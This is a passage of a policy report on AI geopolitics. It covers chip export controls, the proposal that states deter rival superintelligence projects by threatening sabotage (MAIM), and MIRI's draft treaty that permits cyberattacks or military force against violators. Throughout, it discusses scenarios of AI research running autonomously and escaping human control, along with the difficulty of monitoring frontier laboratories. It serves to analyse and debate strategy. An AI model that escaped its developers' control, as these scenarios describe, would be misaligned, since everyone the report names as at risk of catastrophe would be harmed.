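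The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would toughen controls on chipmaking equipment. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions. If they did not, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction to all their chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026). The bill would also restrict servicing at advanced Chinese factories and at three named chipmakers. It had not become law by early December.

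CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the bill's premise, that Washington can align its allies' export controls, politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous. The Dutch and Japanese governments have declined to comment publicly on the bill. ChinaTalk notes that a future president could not undo the restrictions alone, which the two governments might see as an advantage. That would partly answer the allies' complaint about American reliability, but the bill would not stop Washington from selling chips, and the allies would have to accept the deal under threat.

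### Smuggling and distillation

Large numbers of restricted chips have reached China despite the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up there. If each chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that would be about a million chips of the H200's generation, more than the United States approved for sale in those six months.

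Some of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Many such servers are ordinary and legal, but those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that suggests AI hardware. The firm puts the value visible in these statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

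These figures are strong evidence that a lot of AI hardware is getting through, but they do not show exactly how much or who knew. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he now believed smuggling was happening, PBS News reported. He said that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

Chinese developers can also benefit from American computing power without obtaining the chips. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The technique is common and not itself illegal, though the leading American developers forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown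 rivals*, an American official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one of several factors.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese companies' efforts to avoid the controls are the best evidence that the controls have had an effect. The companies would have little reason to buy smuggled servers or rent chips in Malaysia if they could get enough good chips at home. AsiaOne also reports that their demand for computing power is still growing while Beijing holds back imports. So the controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China.

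A large effect on Chinese models is much harder to see. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American ones on 3 December 2026. The true gap is probably wider, because the American companies hold back their strongest systems. Even so, four years of controls have not kept China far from the frontier. We also cannot attribute the whole gap to chips. Brookings cites estimates that private investment in AI was more than 23 times as large in the United States as in China in 2025, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding.

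Supporters of the controls reply that nobody has properly tried them. The Foundation for American Innovation blames the gaps on weaker allied rules and on Chinese front companies that buy for restricted ones. Supporters have a point, because we can learn little from a policy with so many gaps about what a strict one would do. But gaps seem to arise when every member of a coalition has something to sell, so a forecast that assumes perfect enforcement is not much use either.

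Critics argue that the controls have instead helped China's chip industry. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, suggests that they may help Huawei, Cambricon and others in a way that state subsidies could not. The $70 billion figure comes from an investment site and describes an opportunity, not chips that these companies have made and sold. Still, the controls could plausibly have this effect, because a Chinese buyer that cannot rely on Nvidia has good reason to help a local supplier improve.

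China's response to the H200 complicates this argument. If American refusals were the only reason China was replacing American chips with its own, renewed sales should have slowed that effort, but China rejected most of the H200s it could have bought. It had also begun building a chip industry well before 2022. The controls probably made that work more urgent, but lifting them now would not restore China's old dependence on American chips. How quickly China can replace them will depend heavily on manufacturing equipment, for which it still relies on the United States' partners.

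Chip export controls concern the balance between two countries and do not directly reduce the risk that an American laboratory will lose control of an AI system.

### Who pays

The costs of the controls have fallen unevenly. China's share of Nvidia's revenue dropped from 26% in 2022 to 17% in 2024, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA, AMD to Hand Over 15% of China AI Revenue*. But Nvidia's total revenue more than doubled over the period, so its sales to China rose from about $7 billion to $10 billion. The AI boom gave it other customers for nearly everything it could make. In the quarter to October 2026, its licensed sales to China were only about 2% of its revenue.

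ASML has more to lose. According to AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV*, China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025 and was its largest single market. Much of that revenue came from older machines that ASML could still legally sell. ASML too can redirect some sales while other chipmakers are expanding, but each forbidden Chinese order would cost it more if the AI boom ended.

An example with invented numbers shows why a partner might refuse to join a policy that is worthwhile overall. Suppose that denying equipment to a rival is worth 100 in total to the states that fear it: 40 to the leader, 5 to a small country that makes an essential machine, and 55 to everyone else. The policy fails without the small country, which would lose 10 in sales by joining. Together the states would gain a net 90, but the small country would end up 5 worse off because it would bear the whole cost and receive only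 a twentieth of the benefit, so it refuses. This is not free riding, since no other state can do its part.

The leader could pay the supplier a little over 5 and still keep nearly 35, or it could threaten a penalty of more than 5. If the supplier gives in to the threat, the leader keeps the full 40, which probably helps explain why Washington has relied so much on the foreign direct product rule. Everyone else gets 55 and pays nothing in either case.

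Now suppose the leader licenses sales of its own that undo 40% of the policy's effect. The supplier's benefit falls from 5 to 3 and its shortfall rises from 5 to 7, so it needs a larger payment or a harsher threat to stay in the coalition, while the leader earns money from the sales. The H200 deal had this structure. The United States was to take a quarter of the proceeds and had no arrangement to compensate the Netherlands or Japan for the sales their companies had given up.

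Threats also have a delayed effect that these numbers don't include. A company that risks losing customers because it uses American parts has a reason to design them out, and each company that succeeds weakens the rule. Retaliation is another drawback, and it can hurt other states as well as the one that chose the policy. China's limits on rare earths hurt manufacturers in Europe and Japan as well as the United States, but Washington was the one that traded away chip controls to get those limits eased.

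The newest burdens fall on countries that never joined the coalition. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and banks paused loans for data centre projects, according to Nanos and colleagues. Some of those projects were probably ways to get around the controls, but others were ordinary investments whose owners now need a US licence to get the chips they had planned to use.

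## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

Export controls can slow a rival's AI programme but not stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that great powers would go further and disable any project they found threatening enough, and that fear of this could stop states from seeking dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

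### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the fears of rival dominance and loss of control. Either outcome would threaten a state's survival, so its government could decide to stop a rival's project without first working out which was more likely.

They expect the danger to peak during an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build the next ones. In their example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up AI development only tenfold, the developer would make a decade of progress in a year, and a lead of a few months could become impossible to close. They think a developer who ran this process at full speed would probably lose control of it, and they worry that officials who feared defeat would take the risk anyway.

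A state that wanted to stop such a project could escalate in stages. It would start with espionage and move on to secret sabotage. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply, first through cyberattacks and then with physical strikes. At the most extreme stage, it could hit many data centres at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt in quieter ways. They also doubt that a developer could protect itself by building underground. Construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

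*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that MAIM is already the default situation between AI powers and needs no treaty. Misunderstandings could turn it into a war, so the paper also proposes ways to make it safer. Rivals would tell each other which projects would provoke them and how they would respond. They would improve their cyber capabilities so that they did not have to use missiles, and build data centres far from cities. They would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. Inspections would help them distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service, and AI inspectors might eventually do this without revealing trade secrets.

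Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an understanding that states will not fortify their data centres. This is modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will give states a reason to develop verification, so that AI can later advance more safely.

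### Prevention instead of retaliation

The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is looser than the name suggests.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A project that might bring dominance or escape control |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Disables the project |
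| What a state must detect | Missile launches | The purpose and progress of work inside a laboratory |

Under MAD, a state can own nuclear weapons for decades without being attacked, provided it does not use them, whereas under MAIM it can face sabotage just for building the system. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), and think it helps their case. A state threatening sabotage does not need forces that can survive a first strike, because it is not waiting to retaliate. Its victim also does not need to know who was responsible, since fear of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur is.

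Hendrycks and Khoja call such an attack pre-emptive, because they think other states would see a rival with sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat. By the usual definitions it would be preventive, since the rival might have no plan to attack anyone. In September 2025, three months after the United States bombed Fordow, they compared such an attack to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Since then, Iran has kept inspectors out of almost all its nuclear sites, and the United States has fought a much larger war against it. The comparison supports their prediction that states will attack programmes they fear, but it gives little reason to expect stability afterwards.

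### Where is the red line?

Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. A developer could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war, and end up with a system that would have justified one.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the intelligence recursion is a usable red line. They mean fully autonomous research by AI, rather than research in which AI assists people. But AI agents are already central to engineering at the leading laboratories, so the change from assistance to autonomy may be gradual. A company could keep a few engineers to approve the AI's proposals and deny that it had crossed the line. A rival would struggle to prove otherwise without access to the company's records.

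States may also have little time to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if the recursion came too close to superintelligence.

They also argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. This vague threat may have worked, but everyone would notice a national blackout. A threat is much less useful when the state making it cannot tell whether its rival has done what it forbade.

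Hendrycks and Khoja say that if other communication fails, a mild act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far. This works only if the rival recognises the sabotage. Interference that looks like a technical fault might delay the project but would not warn the rival, so a state that wants to send a warning has to give up some of the secrecy that protects it from retaliation.

### Would sabotage deter a determined state?

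Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, three RAND researchers, doubt that even a believable threat would stop a state that badly wants superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the researchers' main reason, which is that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the threat would have to be. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, an attempt costs 15, and rivals have an 80% chance of stopping it. The state can expect 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5 from trying and nothing from giving up, so it tries. If rivals had a 90% chance of stopping it, the state would expect to lose 5 and would give up. The threat of sabotage therefore deters a state only if the sabotage is very likely to succeed, or if the saboteur also threatens to destroy something besides the project.

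Wildeford and Delaney do not expect such a high rate. The developer could rebuild its data centres, train its model elsewhere, spread the work over many sites or, as the discussion of al-Kibar noted, resume from a saved copy. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the policy would be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state. The developer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. If it kept going despite warnings and refused to negotiate, other states would have better evidence of its intentions. Delay and information are real benefits, but they fall well short of a standoff in which nobody dares to try.

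A rival could also copy the model instead of destroying it. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model, which would keep it competitive even if its own developers fell behind. A supporter of MAIM, commenting on their article, suggested that theft should count as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft might reduce the danger of dominance, but it would make loss of control more likely, because two states would then have the dangerous system and each would be in a hurry to use it.

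### Escalation and the alternatives

A state that sabotages a nuclear-armed rival must expect a response. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that nuclear war was a greater risk than possible American dominance. They would then not attack, and their threat of sabotage would be empty. The United States could encourage this view by promising massive retaliation, fortifying its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements.

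Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that rivals would be tempted to attack even if no one had written a theory about it, and that agreed warnings would at least make their behaviour more predictable. This is persuasive about the warnings but less so about the advice to develop better means of sabotage, because those means would give nervous governments more ways to act on a mistake.

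The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues describe threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say those words fit the state seeking dominance. They expect international norms to change as governments come to understand the danger and see sabotage as self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments currently regard training a model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. A coalition would have to persuade its members to reverse that judgement before it could act with their support.

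Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which they hope would deter conflict without disrupting technological progress. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, and rejects threats of preventive war.

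This contradicts Hendrycks and colleagues' advice not to fortify data centres. Resilience gives a rival less reason to attack, because an attack would achieve less, but it also removes one of the few ways the rival could stop a project that was about to escape control. Which policy is safer depends largely on whether premature attacks or loss of control is the greater danger. Governments that disagree about that will also disagree about whether a country that reinforces its data centres is taking a precaution or provoking its rivals.

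### What outsiders can see

All versions of MAIM require states to judge one another's progress. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two mistakes they could make. The United States might see China buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing while China gained a decisive lead.

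Arnold thinks governments would rely too heavily on chips, data centres and compute, which are relatively easy to count. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much but are far harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model it had developed for considerably less than American developers spent on theirs.

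Hendrycks and colleagues put more trust in compute, calling it the most robust tracker of AI capabilities. They cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard tests. The models in their chart range from about 10^22 to 10^25 operations, and across a thousandfold range, models with more compute will nearly always do better. The correlation is much less useful for comparing two frontier projects when one uses only two or three times as much compute as the other, which is the comparison a government would face when deciding whether to attack.

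Outsiders may also get compute figures wrong, since they have to estimate them when a developer does not publish them. Errors would make compute a less reliable warning sign, because outsiders use existing models to judge how much compute a dangerous model needs. If they believe that a worrying American model took 3 × 10^26 operations when it took 1 × 10^26, they might ignore a rival's training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, although it could produce a model at least as capable. If they instead overestimate the size of the rival's run, they may think its model is more dangerous than it is.

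Better algorithms would make any fixed compute threshold less useful over time. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 9 × 10^26 operations today would take 1 × 10^26 in two years. Compute can still help a government rule out groups that have far too few chips, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a well-equipped laboratory is weeks from superintelligence.

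Inspectors could see more, but states have good reasons to keep them out. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so alike that an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart would expose commercial and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. This might help with weapons, but it would do little about superintelligence, which a civilian company with no military customers could build.

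The threat of sabotage makes the problem worse, because a state that lets inspectors into its data centres may be helping its rivals choose targets. Iran may have kept inspectors away from bombed sites partly for this reason. Espionage is no easier for a state to accept, because a spy who can monitor a project may also be able to steal from it, as Arnold notes.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the RAND volume, thinks this uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years and worries most about the years before then, when states know something important is coming but cannot judge how close their rivals are. She therefore thinks a faster race could be safer than a slow one if governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. Miles Brundage argues in effect that speed is the danger, because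 developers in a hurry neglect safety. AI has advanced quickly so far, but Kreps's condition has not been met, because the leading companies have kept their strongest models to themselves.

Uncertainty might also prevent an attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper summary republished in Argentina, notes that leaders may hesitate to take great risks when they do not know how large or how close a danger is. President Bush took roughly this position on Syria's reactor. Uncertainty might offer less protection if governments came to believe that they would never get a clearer warning. The Center for a New American Security's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a distinct or observable event.

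### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash studied what might lead a state to attack over AGI. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes their four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive actions would work, what the state would lose by taking them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to arrive suddenly, bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and give whoever gets it first a lasting lead. If AI spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that had fallen behind would have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

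After considering three scenarios, they judged, as mentioned earlier, that war is unlikely but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. A plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly would know what AGI could do and might expect it to protect against retaliation. A state that was behind would have to attack a stronger opponent over a system that did not yet exist.

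This is a problem for MAIM, which relies mainly on states that are behind to restrain the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, those states are less likely to attack than the leader is, and their threats may not be very believable. The leader might instead attack them to stop them from catching up. MAIM could still matter before anyone had AGI, but would offer little protection afterwards.

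James Fearon questions whether a nuclear power would have enough reason to attack. He thinks AGI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent or defend itself completely against nuclear attack. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can therefore prevail even if its army and economy are smaller. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. By this reasoning, China could resist an American government that had AGI, and the United States could resist a Chinese one, so neither would need to start a war to avoid being conquered.

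Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. Fearon's points about decoys and untested attacks seem stronger on whether a sensible leader would rely on a first strike. But he says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so his argument addresses the fear of dominance and not the fear of losing control.

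It would also fail to prevent an attack if leaders did not believe it. Mueller stresses leaders' beliefs for this reason, and sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into three groups. A state can protect its AI industry so that an attack would probably fail, although this is expensive and leaves the attacker free to look for weak points. It can threaten retaliation, but such threats are less convincing against small attacks and may be useless if it cannot identify the attacker. Or it can offer reassurance and rewards, such as shared technology, to make peace more attractive to its rival. States will probably combine these approaches, but they cannot fully pursue all of them at once, because a data centre that can withstand any attack does not reassure a rival that wants to be able to stop the project.

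Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military power. This creates a problem for coalition builders, because governments will not accept the burdens of preventive action unless they think AGI is very dangerous, but the same belief makes them more likely to support, or carry out, a premature attack. Clark describes a similar dilemma about how much to tell policymakers. Dire warnings about loss of control may be somewhat safer than predictions of dominance, because they also give a state a reason to stop its own project.

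### Where the allies are

Most of this work is about the United States and China. Hendrycks and colleagues write in general terms about "states", but their diagram of what might follow an American superintelligence project includes only those two countries. Wildeford and Delaney state in a footnote that they assume an American lead and a Chinese threat. Mueller focuses on the same pair, though he says most of his argument applies to other attackers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game whose two primary actors are the United States and China. None of these works explains how a coalition would decide whether to sabotage a project, but what they say about allies suggests where disputes would arise.

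An American AI project may depend on data centres or factories in other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues list chip factories among the possible targets, and the most important of these are in Taiwan. Mueller suggests that spare capacity in allied countries would make an AI industry harder to cripple, but it would also give an attacker reasons to strike those countries. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran was not trying to prevent superintelligence, but both countries were attacked because they hosted an American company's computers.

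Following the advice to build data centres far from cities would protect civilians, but an attack on a remote site in an allied country would still be an attack on that country. Its government would have to decide whether to respond, even if it had no say over the model inside.

Arnold includes frontier laboratories in allied European countries, such as Mistral in France, among those that rivals would need to watch. He thinks American and allied intelligence services are at a disadvantage because Chinese institutions are closed. The United States would therefore benefit from its partners' information, but a partner might be reluctant to share it if it could lead to sabotage. The partner could share its assessment but withhold details that would help with an attack, as the United States says it did with Israel before the bombing of al-Kibar. This would distance the partner somewhat from a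 decision to attack, but would not enable it to prevent one.

A state that could not safely retaliate against the United States might instead retaliate against an ally that is weaker or easier to reach. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur. For allies this is a disadvantage, because the victim may blame a country that had no part in the attack. Some allies also have more to fear from AGI itself. Fearon's reassurance applies to states with nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AGI might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

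Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a state began an intelligence recursion, even its allies would have good reason for grave concern, because they too would suffer if it lost control of the process. They do not say whether this concern would lead the allies to sabotage the project. An ally may know more than a rival about what is happening in American laboratories, but it also has more to lose by interfering.

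The threshold rule from earlier shows why an ally would probably choose a milder response than sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ally would lose 100 if an American laboratory lost control of its AI. Secret sabotage has a 30% chance of preventing this, but the ally would lose 40 by trying it, mostly through lost protection. The belief threshold for sabotage is 40 ÷ (0.3 × 100), which is more than 1, so the ally would not sabotage the laboratory even if it were certain of disaster. Asking for inspections has only a 10% chance of success, but the ally would lose only 3, which gives a threshold of 0.3. An ally that put the probability of disaster at 40% would therefore ask for inspections.

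America's rivals are therefore the most likely to sabotage an American project, even though a loss of control would endanger its allies just as much. The United States could restrain an ally's project more gently, by withholding chips or access to its models. But if the United States had a monopoly on AGI and wanted to keep it, it might still see an ally's project as a threat. Burdette and Demelash's finding would then be worrying for America's allies as well as its rivals.

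Under this theory, sabotage also becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage if "any rival" finds a project unacceptable, which leaves the decision to whichever capable state is most easily alarmed. If five states each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a project had to be stopped, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41%. An agreement on red lines between the United States and China would not determine what Russia would tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

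Having more states involved could also lead to too little action, because each can wait for another to take the risk of stopping a project. Low-risk, secret sabotage might still happen too often, since one nervous government can carry it out alone. Riskier measures, such as a missile strike, might not happen even when most governments agreed they were necessary.

Allies might have a calming effect if they shared control of a project. Mueller suggests that even a multinational project without China could reassure Beijing, if Chinese leaders thought that America's partners would restrain Washington. CNAS recommends that the United States open channels on AI with both its allies and China, and that American officials hold an exercise on when and how they might act to keep China from reaching AGI. Washington's partners have an interest in joining that exercise, since some of them host the bases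 and factories that an intervention, or the response to it, would involve.

Brundage comes closest to describing a coalition that could make such threats. He proposes common safety standards, with penalties that escalate from lost access to chips and cloud computing to tariffs and sanctions. In extreme cases, complying states would jointly threaten "security actions". He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike because the target would have broken a known rule. A frightened rival strikes partly because no such rule exists. Partners would know in advance what they might have to support, but they would still need to agree on who decides that a state has broken the rule. The Security Council failed to settle that question before the invasion of Iraq.

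## Draft treaties that would let a coalition enforce a halt

Two draft treaties try to settle, before any crisis, which AI projects states should forbid, who may decide that someone has broken the rules, and what the other members may then do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the more detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. The other, published later, would begin with middle powers and assumes that neither superpower will help. Both would stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers knew how to do it safely, which MIRI thinks could take decades.

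### What the MIRI draft would limit

The MIRI draft limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model and how many chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites. It measures chips against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No controls |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it first |
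| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| A cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

People could keep using existing models, but the limit on training new ones is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times the permitted computation to train. MIRI chose a cautious limit because nobody can tell in advance what a model of a given size will be able to do. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a hidden cluster of that size would do little to help someone cheat.

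MIRI cites a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, 10^24 operations would within five years achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today. The draft therefore also restricts research on general training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

Members would have 120 days to declare their larger clusters and move them into monitored facilities. Inspectors could measure power use, repeat declared computations, or insist on slow connections between chips, which let people run an existing model but make it impractical to train a new one. Research is much harder to check. The draft relies on auditors in sensitive organisations, asylum for whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, but MIRI concedes that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach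 to AI. Scher (2025), who co-wrote the draft, also acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

The August 2025 draft is already out of date in one respect. It assumed that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors would mainly have to detect new training. AI agents now do much of that research, so inspectors would also need to know what existing models were working on. MIRI warned that this might become impossible to verify if states waited too long.

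### Who decides that a member has cheated?

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. A technical body under the Council would handle inspections and update the limits. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

A government that suspected another member of a violation would notify that member, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The Council could then order a short-notice inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

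These procedures could work well against countries other than the United States and China. They are weak against those two, the countries most likely to build superintelligence, because each could veto an inspection of its own laboratories or a finding against itself. MIRI proposes that each also run a separate verification effort through its intelligence services and receive everything the technical body learns. If one had good spies, the other could not use its veto to conceal a violation for long, but the two would again be arguing over secret evidence.

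A member could leave with 12 months' notice if it first gave up or disabled its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It would remain open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. MIRI admits that it is hard to create barriers to leaving, and recalls that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions in order to have nuclear weapons. It mentions stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. These would address the commitment problem by giving each state real power over the clusters its rival's strength depends on, but they would also tempt either state to use them in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

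### Article XII: from sanctions to force

Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the target has joined the treaty. Except in urgent cases, members must try other measures first, such as sanctions, freezing assets, refusing visas and appealing to the Security Council. After that, they may sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military force.

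The article is meant to keep such attacks narrow. The attacker must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate or treat a measured operation as aggression. The Council would review each action only afterwards, and the United States or China could veto a finding against its own attack.

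The definitions make force easier to justify than the phrase "credible evidence" suggests. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a coalition would avoid an argument about purpose like the one over al-Kibar. But an unauthorised training run no larger than DeepSeek-V3's could expose a country to attack.

Article XII calls these operations pre-emptive self-defence, though most would be preventive by the usual definitions. Members can promise one another not to object to the operations, but they cannot waive the rights of a state that never joined. Article 103 of the United Nations Charter also gives the Charter priority over other treaties.

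MIRI cites the June 2025 bombing of Iran as a precedent, while noting that a measure with a precedent is possible but may not work. That example is discouraging because inspectors lost most of their access after the strikes.

The draft requires members only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against outsiders, so a member with doubts about force could stay out of an attack without breaking the treaty. However, the word "reasonable" would cause disputes. If this clause had applied when Spain closed its airspace during the war with Iran in 2026, the United States could have called the closure impeding, and Spain could have answered that the war was unreasonable.

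### The comparison with wartime coalitions

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that the best analogy for the agreement is a wartime alliance between rivals. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, and the Western Allies joined the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan, and the United States and Iran both fought the Islamic State in Iraq. MIRI also uses the comparison to defend the cost of a halt, noting that the Second World War took more than 40% of American GDP at its peak.

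These examples show that governments can cooperate without trusting or liking each other. But in most of them, an enemy army was already advancing. Churchill did not have to persuade Stalin that Germany was dangerous, because Germany had just invaded the Soviet Union. A coalition against superintelligence would have to form while its members could still doubt that superintelligence would ever exist. MIRI accepts that a critic could say the threat is not clear, external or defeatable, and replies that it will become clearer with time. Governments may have little time left to negotiate by then.

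Wartime coalitions also tend to break up when the danger recedes, as the American-Soviet alliance did after 1945. A successful halt might make the danger seem smaller, and governments would then ask why they were giving up the benefits of AI.

MIRI lists other drawbacks. The agreement would surrender the American lead in AI, cost industry and investors money, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could abuse its surveillance powers. There was also no political will for it in 2025, though MIRI's *Summary* points out that political will for a policy is often missing until a crisis. It suggests that the United States and China start by jointly promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of large training runs.

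States outside the agreement would cause further strain. In a separate reply to critics, MIRI says that early members would bear most of the cost of monitoring outsiders, while researchers might move abroad and companies might lobby against joining. It proposes attracting members by offering access to supervised chips, and banning imports of AI services from countries that stay out. These incentives would probably bring in many governments that did not share MIRI's fears, much as some states joined the invasion of Iraq to please Washington. Such members would help track chips but might be less useful in a confrontation.

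Taiwan and its chip factories would need a special arrangement, because China does not recognize Taiwan as a state. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement that already lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities, though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### A coalition without the superpowers

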